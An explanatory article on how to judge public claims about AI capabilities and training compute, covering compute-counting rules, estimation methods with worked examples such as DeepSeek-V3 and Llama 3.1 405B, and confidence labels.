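# Evidence standards for public claims about AI capabilities and training compute

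## Claims about AI capabilities and compute, and who relies on them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish figures about them, and so do outside researchers. A capability claim is a public statement that a model, or AI in general, can or cannot do a kind of task. A compute claim is a public statement of how much computation was used to train a model. Governments write compute figures into law, and investors and customers consider capability figures when deciding what to invest in or buy. Often only the developer, the organisation that trained the model, has the records needed to check a figure.

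On 9 November 2026, the US company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new models had "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours". Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language exact enough for a computer program to check every step. Anyone with the finished file can run the checker instead of taking Anthropic's word that the proof is correct. The 30-hour figure is harder to assess. A reader would want to know how many copies of the model worked at once, how much of the proof already existed in formal libraries, what people contributed, and whether earlier attempts had failed.

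On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and some took far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. No checker exists for a claim like this, and nobody outside Anthropic can see its training logs. To believe the claim, a reader would need to know which models "most" leaves out, which operations Anthropic counted, and whether the figure matches the logs.

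### Basic terms

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a common measure of its size. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the largest models today are trained on tens of trillions.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare compute to the distance a car travels, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion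 FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of these chips would need about a year at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards it for completing tasks, such as writing code or solving science problems. A compute figure may cover one stage or both. McCandlish clarified that his figure covers both, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

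A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, which total more than 6,000 hours of professional work according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the headline score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best AI agent scored 2.5 percent when the benchmark launched in 2025. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent, a record at the time, The Decoder reported.

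Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, reasoning time and surrounding software. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan gives an example from 2024. OpenAI prompted its GPT-4o model to reason in steps and announced a score of 88.7 percent on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The scores it showed for competing models came from tests without that prompt. Under the same conditions as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent.

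### Why compute serves as a proxy for capability

Nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters, and testing for them takes time and requires a finished model. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is easier to measure. Heim and Koessler argue that it is inexpensive to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that an outside party such as a cloud provider could verify it without learning the developer's trade secrets.

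Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, by which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as developers increase training compute. Lower loss tends to accompany better performance on tasks. The pattern is clear when differences in compute are large. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, by the estimates in Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, and is far more capable.

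When differences are small, compute is only loosely linked to loss, and loss to capability. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, and RL can raise capability without changing pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures, discussed the uses and drawbacks of loss as a measure, and compared OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and the later o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a scale that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, concluded that GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5 but was still the state of the art at its release.

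Training compute is a loose proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler cite research in which changes made after pretraining improved models as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If that is right, a reader who knows only that one model took three times as much compute as another can conclude little about which is better. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve closer examination.

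When a developer publishes no training details, outsiders sometimes infer a model's training compute from its capabilities. Epoch AI does this using benchmark scores. On models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such an estimate is useful for filling a gap in a database, but it is not independent evidence of the model's capability, because it is derived from the model's benchmark scores.

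### Who publishes the figures

A developer has its training logs and the results of every test it ran, including unpublished ones, while outsiders have to infer the numbers it reports. The developer also has the most to gain from a good impression. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A developer can easily make its model look better by choosing which results to publish. Chan notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for its own model a few months before.

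Developers can also have innocent reasons for withholding figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the company's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). When developers do publish, they may benefit from a low compute figure, which makes the company look efficient and may keep a model under a legal threshold. However, there is some reason to believe McCandlish's low figure, because he also called for regulating models from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards and accepted that this would affect Anthropic more than most developers. He said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but conceded that it cannot see their data.

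Anthropic is also an outsider on that last point. Rivals publish comparisons with one another's models and sometimes get them wrong. In 2024 Anthropic compared its new Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo, then the current version, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. He did not consider Anthropic's choice unreasonable, because the older scores were the ones OpenAI had published when it released GPT-4.

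Evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models or examine developers' evidence. They know their own test results at first hand, but otherwise depend on what developers show them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used loss figures that OpenAI had published for 13 models. They calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, and described what further data would help to interpret the change. Their analysis was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish the figures. Evaluators have a good incentive to be right, because their reputations depend on it, but they also need developers to give them access again. When METR studied AI research inside Anthropic in 2026, the company redacted much of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, according to the staff's own account,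 which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

Academics usually have even less access, and they cannot test some models at all. Chan mentions an early version of GPT-3.5 that outside researchers can no longer run. Academics can publish their methods in full and rarely have a product to sell, though a surprising result helps their careers.

Estimators such as Epoch AI specialise in inference. Epoch AI, founded in 2021, keeps public databases of AI models and says the UK government is among those who cite its research. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extended its estimates to the computing capacity that five leading developers use. An estimator benefits from being the place where people look up numbers, which gives it a motive to fill gaps. Its information often comes from developers. In 2025 Anthropic told the writer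 Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The blogger Willison (2025) reproduced this correction. Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from remarks about the cost and entered 3.4 × 10²⁵ in its table.

One remark from a developer can lead outsiders to revise their estimates substantially. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, had estimated from prices and hardware that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov halved his estimate of the hardware involved and lowered his estimate of the models' active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion.

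### Who acts on the figures

Regulators use compute to decide which models need attention. Under the European Union's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues add that courts could treat compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, even where no statute mentions compute. Errors in compute estimates matter most to regulators when they could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is 1.6 times the European threshold, but the method's average error is a factor of 2.2, so the estimate alone cannot establish whether the model is above the threshold.

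A company may present the same fact differently to investors and to the public. The risk factors in Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus included a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model. In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks as a safety measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Its author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

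Customers mostly need to know whether a model will do their own work. Chan advises trying it on that work and ignoring benchmark differences of less than one percentage point. Safety researchers base plans on compute figures. Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement, would let developers share better algorithms openly, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters too, which is why backslashN took McCandlish's statement as bad news. Voters have to judge proposals such as Amodei's for federal AI legislation, but they will seldom see more of the evidence than a headline.

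### Four properties of a claim

When people call a claim reliable, they run together four properties that are useful to distinguish. A claim is true if it matches the facts. It is well supported if its author's evidence justifies how confidently the author states it. It is checkable if other people can get enough evidence to test it. It is correctly understood if readers take from it what its author's evidence supports and no more.

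Whether a claim is true, whether evidence supports it, and whether outsiders can check it are separate questions. Epoch AI's benchmark method has a published track record that supports its estimates, but it estimated the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2 at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Someone who guessed last January, without evidence, that a certain Claude model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train may have been right. McCandlish's statement may well be true, and Anthropic's logs may fully support it, but outsiders cannot check it.

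When a claim can be checked, the result may go against whoever made it. Chan was able to correct the comparison between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 because other researchers had published their test code. Readers can also misunderstand a claim whose wording is accurate. OpenAI's caption disclosed the special prompt behind GPT-4o's 88.7 percent, but a reader who compared the bars in the chart would still have overestimated the model's lead. Chan thinks specific benchmark claims are almost always correct, but the headlines built on them often mislead.

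McCandlish's statement covered most of the models Anthropic released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier. Within a day, backslashN had also changed the scope of this claim by summarising it as being about Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part". Nesov replied that the original wording was consistent with larger totals for Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models.

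### Burden and standard of proof

Disputes about such figures often depend on two further questions, which lawyers distinguish as the burden of proof (who must supply the evidence) and the standard of proof (how much evidence is enough).

A legal presumption like the one in the AI Act puts the burden of proof on a developer who thinks a model above the threshold is harmless. Where no rule compels disclosure, the burden in practice falls on outsiders, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and can wait for others to estimate it.

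The number of models counted as exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP depends on the standard of evidence. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above this threshold and graded its confidence in each. Only nine received the top grade, "high-precision". Another 22 models, which are not on the list, probably fall below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. The count is therefore nine for a reader who requires good documentation, 33 for one who accepts a best guess, and up to 55 for one who wants to include every possible case.

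An evidence standard that one party can barely meet may be easy for another to meet. Epoch AI had to estimate the training compute of Claude 3 Opus from test scores and a resemblance to GPT-4, but Anthropic could replace that estimate with an exact count from its own records.

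## What counts as training compute

Even a developer with complete records can honestly report different training compute figures for the same model, depending on which operations it counts. Besides pretraining and reinforcement learning, some counts include failed runs and experiments, the computation used to generate training data, or the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the released model learned from.

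Leaving out the stages after pretraining used to make little difference to a model's compute figure. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in later stages, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason in steps, they put the later stages at about 20 percent of total training compute, all of which a pretraining figure would leave out.

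Experiments make a much larger difference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other uses. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and without them it falls to 12.2 percent. Epoch AI warns that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

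Counting experiments as well as the final training run can change which of two models used more compute. GPT-5's final run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more in total when experiments are included. The evidence is OpenAI's R&D spending on compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. This evidence is indirect because the spending is company-wide, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of it went towards GPT-5.

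The right count depends on what the reader wants to know. A regulator who wants a rough guide to a model's abilities needs the computation that shaped its parameters. An investor asking what the model cost to develop also needs the computation used for experiments. The final run may be a better guide to what it would cost a competitor to catch up, since, as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies can skip much of the experimenting.

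### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-known confusion of this kind concerns DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures. The company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining and the later stages took a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or about 57 days on the whole cluster. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million.

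According to a caveat in the V3 paper, reproduced in heise online's *DeepSeek*, the figure covers only the model's official training. It excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes.

Willison took the figure to mean that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. He also compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million). Both statements are defensible if "train" refers to the model's final training. By January 2025 the figure had spread much more widely, and many people took it as the cost of creating V3 from scratch.

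Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* objected that the numbers in circulation were "not yet true". Interconnects later added a correction that the objection applied to the public reaction, because DeepSeek itself had stated that its $5.6 million figure was not the full cost. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, estimated a far higher total cost for DeepSeek's hardware and development. heise online concluded that the $5.6 million was probably only a small part of the total cost.

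These estimates do not contradict DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek priced the chip time for training one model at a hypothetical rental rate, while SemiAnalysis estimated what the company had spent. To refute the $5.576 million figure, a critic would have to show that the training took more GPU-hours than DeepSeek reported, or that $2 per GPU-hour was an unreasonable price. The popular reading of the figure would be right only if DeepSeek had spent next to nothing on earlier research, which the caveat makes hard to believe. If V3's training took the same share of R&D spending as the final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total would be roughly $25 million to $58 million. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek resembles those companies, so this range only illustrates how much the choice of which costs to count could matter. It also excludes the purchase price of the hardware.

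DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure has some independent support. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas and the model's published size to predict a training run of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is within about 10 percent of DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure. Because the check relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model, it shows that the published figures are consistent with one another but cannot rule out that DeepSeek misreported them all. The same calculation gives a cost of $2.9 million, only a little over half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes cheaper computation.

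### Where rule-makers draw the boundary

If each developer chooses its own boundary, nobody can compare the results. Several bodies have therefore proposed common rules. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives the recommendations of an industry group whose members develop AI models:

- count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision;
- calculate the total from the model's design or from chip time, depending on the circumstances;
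- leave out recomputation, in which a chip repeats a calculation to avoid storing the result in memory;
- leave out versions of the model that the developer discarded;
- treat separately trained models as one model only if the developer has also trained them together;
- accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent;
- where several variants of one model exceed a threshold, report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

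The Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It excludes recomputation because this saves memory without making the model more capable. Both arguments treat compute as a proxy for capability. But the exclusions also allow a developer to keep large parts of its development work out of a regulator's view, particularly if the developer decides for itself what counts as a discarded branch.

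Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer assessing whether its model poses systemic risk should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other models, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A developer can therefore have two correct figures for the same model.

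The Commission makes exceptions to the broad principle. Developers may leave out model evaluations, recomputation, and research that improved the model only through lessons people learned. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission, propose that in doubtful cases developers count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. This test often gives the same result as the Commission's rules, but not for synthetic data, which is training data that another model has generated.

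| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission, for systemic risk | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded versions and experiments | Out | Out, if only people learned from them | Out |
| Reused parameters | In, if the developer combines models and trains them further | In | In, but often only the largest component |
| Private synthetic data | No rule | In, with rejected samples | Out, if other models could use it |
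| Public synthetic data | No rule | Out | Out, if other models could use it |
| Training a teacher model | No rule | Out | Usually out |

### Arguments over the disputed items

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained and released for public download. The argument for counting the original training is that its results are still in the parameters. If a company uses 10²³ FLOP to adapt a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the smaller number accurately measures the company's own effort but is a very poor guide to what the model can do.

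On the other hand, the company did not pay for the original training and may not know how much compute it took. Its competitors can download the same model, so the larger figure is also a poor measure of the company's resources. The Commission's decision to count reused parameters seems right for a threshold meant to identify capable models. If a claim is about how cheaply a company built something, the company's own contribution is also relevant, provided the claim mentions the borrowed model.

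Training compute is harder to add up when a developer combines several models. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer joining ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one. The full sum is 10²⁶ FLOP, but the combined model may be little more capable than its parts. They recommend counting only the largest component in such cases, but concede that a developer could exploit this by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. When a developer instead averages the parameters of models that share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the compute used to specialise each version.

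**Synthetic data.** Producing data can take far more computation than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training would give a figure more than 500 times too low. The moves depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different program, so under Erben and colleagues' test the developer should count all of this computation.

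Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could use equally well. Such data resembles text written by people, which nobody counts as compute. An auditor would struggle to find the synthetic parts of a dataset or to establish which model generated them. Counting the generation would also disadvantage a company that makes its own data relative to one that buys the same data. These objections are reasonable, but as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

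As a compromise, the Commission counts the compute used to generate data that the public cannot access. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Suppose a model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and fine-tuning, and the developer used another 3 × 10²⁴ to run a second model that wrote practice problems. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. If the developer made the problems public, the total would fall to 8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, even though the model's parameters would be the same.

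In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Much of the student's ability can come from the compute used to train the teacher, so leaving that compute out of the student's total makes the student look unusually efficient. Epoch AI raises the same problem for synthetic data, asking whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data.

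If a student model's total includes its teacher model's training compute, it is hard to decide how much to count. A developer may use one teacher for a dozen students and also sell access to the teacher as a product. If every student's total includes the full amount, the same operations are counted a dozen times, and there is no agreed way to divide them up. Sometimes the student's developer can't obtain the number. For example, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, and MiniMax has no access to Claude's training logs.

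The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher model, but its rule on private synthetic data seems to cover the compute used to run the teacher to produce examples for the student. Erben and colleagues would also count the compute used to run a teacher that guides the student during training, and would add the teacher's own training only where the two models learn from each other. Leaving out the teacher's training is workable, but it makes compute a weaker proxy for capability, because a low figure for a distilled model is weak evidence that the model lacks capability. Epoch AI notes that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, and that developers now rely heavily on methods such as distillation, which compute rules often miss.

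**Safety training.** A regulator might want to exempt the computation used to make a model safer, so as not to discourage safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against this because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and the two purposes are hard to separate. An exemption might also make little difference to the total. Anthropic reported that safety work accounted for 6 percent of its AI R&D compute in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. That share includes research as well as training, so it gives only a rough idea of how much an exemption would remove from one model's total.

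Some of these disputes have little effect on the final number. Erben and colleagues estimate that the Allen Institute for AI used about 5 × 10²⁰ extra FLOP to train its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. Developers could help readers by stating which large items their figures include.

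### Chips, dollars and gigawatts

Companies disclose the size of their computing clusters and budgets more readily than the training compute of a particular model, but a chip count only limits how much compute a developer could have used in a given time. In July 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in its Memphis cluster. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and training typically achieves 20 to 60 percent of that rate, according to Erben and colleagues. At those rates, the cluster would need between 19 and 58 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A reader cannot calculate a model's training compute from the number of chips without also knowing how long xAI used the cluster for that model and how efficiently.

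Spending figures also mix different activities. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The prospectus later gave a total of $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express, which is fairly close to the outside estimate. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic manages its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose the split between training and research. Even if it did, the figures would cover many models and experiments.

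Gigawatts are an even less direct measure of training compute, because they measure electrical power. In April 2026 OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo arguing that it had a large advantage over Anthropic in computing capacity. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts available in 2025, three times as much as the year before, and estimated that Anthropic ended the year with 1.4. OpenAI expected to reach the low double digits in 2027, compared with 7 to 8 gigawatts for Anthropic.

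OpenAI knows its own capacity, but its figure for Anthropic is an outsider's estimate, and OpenAI had an interest in showing investors a wide gap. Even if both numbers are right, they do not show that OpenAI's models took 36 percent more training compute than Anthropic's. A gigawatt supports more operations on newer chips than on older ones, and both companies also use their capacity to serve customers. OpenAI's argument in the memo was mostly about customers, and it told investors that compute had become "a product constraint". The 1.4 gigawatt figure is also consistent with McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, since a company can use only a small part of its capacity to train any one model.

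## How training compute is estimated

Outsiders have three main ways to estimate a model's training compute. They can count the operations that the model's design requires, multiply chip time by chip speed, or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. According to *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, the group uses the developer's own figure if there is one and otherwise counts operations. It uses hardware details when it cannot count operations, and test scores when little else is available.

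### Counting operations

When a language model processes a token, each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. This is the forward pass. During training, the computer must then work out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is about six per parameter per token:

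training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the same data several times, every pass counts.

The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts, so only the active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Epoch AI multiplied 6 by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens to get about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

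To use this method, an outsider must know the number of active parameters and tokens and assume that the formula omits little of the computation. The formula ignores some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the text, and this computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula for models trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The formula also overestimates compute if the developer keeps some parameters fixed during training, because a fixed parameter needs about four operations per token instead of six. A developer can apply the formula before training starts, using only the planned size of the model and its dataset.

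### Multiplying chip time by chip speed

The hardware method needs no information about the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the chip's maximum speed for a given number format. Chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. They fall short because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI considers utilisation of 30 to 50 percent typical of large training runs.

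OpenAI disclosed that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilisation and 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak rate is 125 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying the peak rate by the utilisation and the number of seconds in 2,500 days gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A wrong guess about the number format can change a compute estimate more than a wrong guess about utilisation. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model on one V100 chip for a week, but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

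Utilisation can also fall outside the usual range. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, follows the European Commission's guidelines for calculating training compute and gives a rare comparison of assumed and measured utilisation. The developer measured utilisation at each stage of training its smaller model and applied the results to the larger one, which gave an estimate of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model. The chips could have performed 7.1 × 10²³ operations at their peak rate, so the applied utilisation averages about 65 percent. Assuming 30 percent throughout would have given less than half the developer's estimate. Both figures are far below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but an error of that size could change whether a model closer to the threshold is counted as exceeding it.

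For DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, the usual assumption that chips achieve 30 to 50 percent of their peak rate leads to an overestimate. Pretraining took about 2.66 million chip-hours, and Epoch AI calculated that the chips must have achieved about 23 percent of their peak rate. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and used the usual range would have estimated between 4.3 × 10²⁴ and 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, up to 2.2 times too high.

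Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. It is simple, works for any training technique, and requires developers to reveal less about their models. Its main drawback is that it cannot separate different kinds of work done on the same chips at the same time. If the rules exempt some operations, a developer may have to run them on separate hardware to keep them out of the total.

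### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer publishes neither the model's design nor its hardware use, test scores may be the best evidence left. Epoch AI uses them as follows:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for the model in question and for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the known models' scores to their compute.
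3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results across all benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute it knew, hiding those figures and estimating them from the models' scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

The method works only if the unknown model converts compute into scores about as efficiently as the known ones. Because efficiency improves over time, Epoch AI left out known models that were less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family. Leaving them out cannot correct for later improvements. DeepSeek-V3 clearly outperforms Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute to train, so inferring V3's compute from Llama's scores would give too high an estimate. Epoch AI therefore did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0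 Pro, which Google released later than the other models being estimated.

Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation while answering and so may score higher than their training compute alone would suggest. Most leading models now work this way, so the method is of little use at the frontier.

### All three methods applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is old by the field's standards, but few developers of larger models have published all the inputs the calculations need. It is also dense, and the stages after pretraining added only about 1 percent to its compute, so there is little dispute about what to count.

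| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Detailed operation count | Also accounts for attention and text length | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware | 30.84 million H100-hours × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Test scores | Hiding only this model's compute | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Test scores | Hiding the whole Llama 3 family's compute | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

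The inputs are fairly well supported. Willison gives the same number of chip-hours but rounds the dataset to 15 trillion tokens, which would lower the first result to 3.6 × 10²⁵. Using the more precise 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, the same figure that Erben and colleagues give. Epoch AI uses the same peak rate for 16-bit operations. Meta used 16,384 chips, so 30.84 million chip-hours would take about 78 days on the full cluster, a plausible length for a training run.

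The hardware method assumes 40 percent utilisation. At 30 percent it gives 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50 percent 5.5 × 10²⁵. It would match the simple count at about 35 percent. The detailed count closes part of the gap at 40 percent because it includes the attention operations that the simple formula omits. Chip failures probably explain very little of the gap, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that such failures lowered utilisation during Llama 3's training by only about 1 percent.

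The count and the hardware calculation differ by about 16 percent, which is good agreement for estimates made by an outsider. Even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs, these two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, according to research that Erben and colleagues cite. The test-score estimates are less stable, ranging from 2.6 to 4.6 × 10²⁵ depending on which other models Epoch AI used to fit the curves. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the test-score method gave 2.0 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 6.3 × 10²⁴, an error that would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

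### Confidence labels and the case of GPT-4

Epoch AI's database gives each model a point estimate and one of three labels, which stand for 90% intervals:

| Label | The true value should lie within | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure, or all important inputs except utilisation |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | Some inputs are ambiguous, such as the number format |
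| Speculative | A factor of about 31 | The estimator had to guess the main inputs from credible ranges |

Each model has a single label for its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and the label reflects whichever of these is most uncertain. A model with well-documented compute could therefore have a poor label because its parameter count is uncertain.

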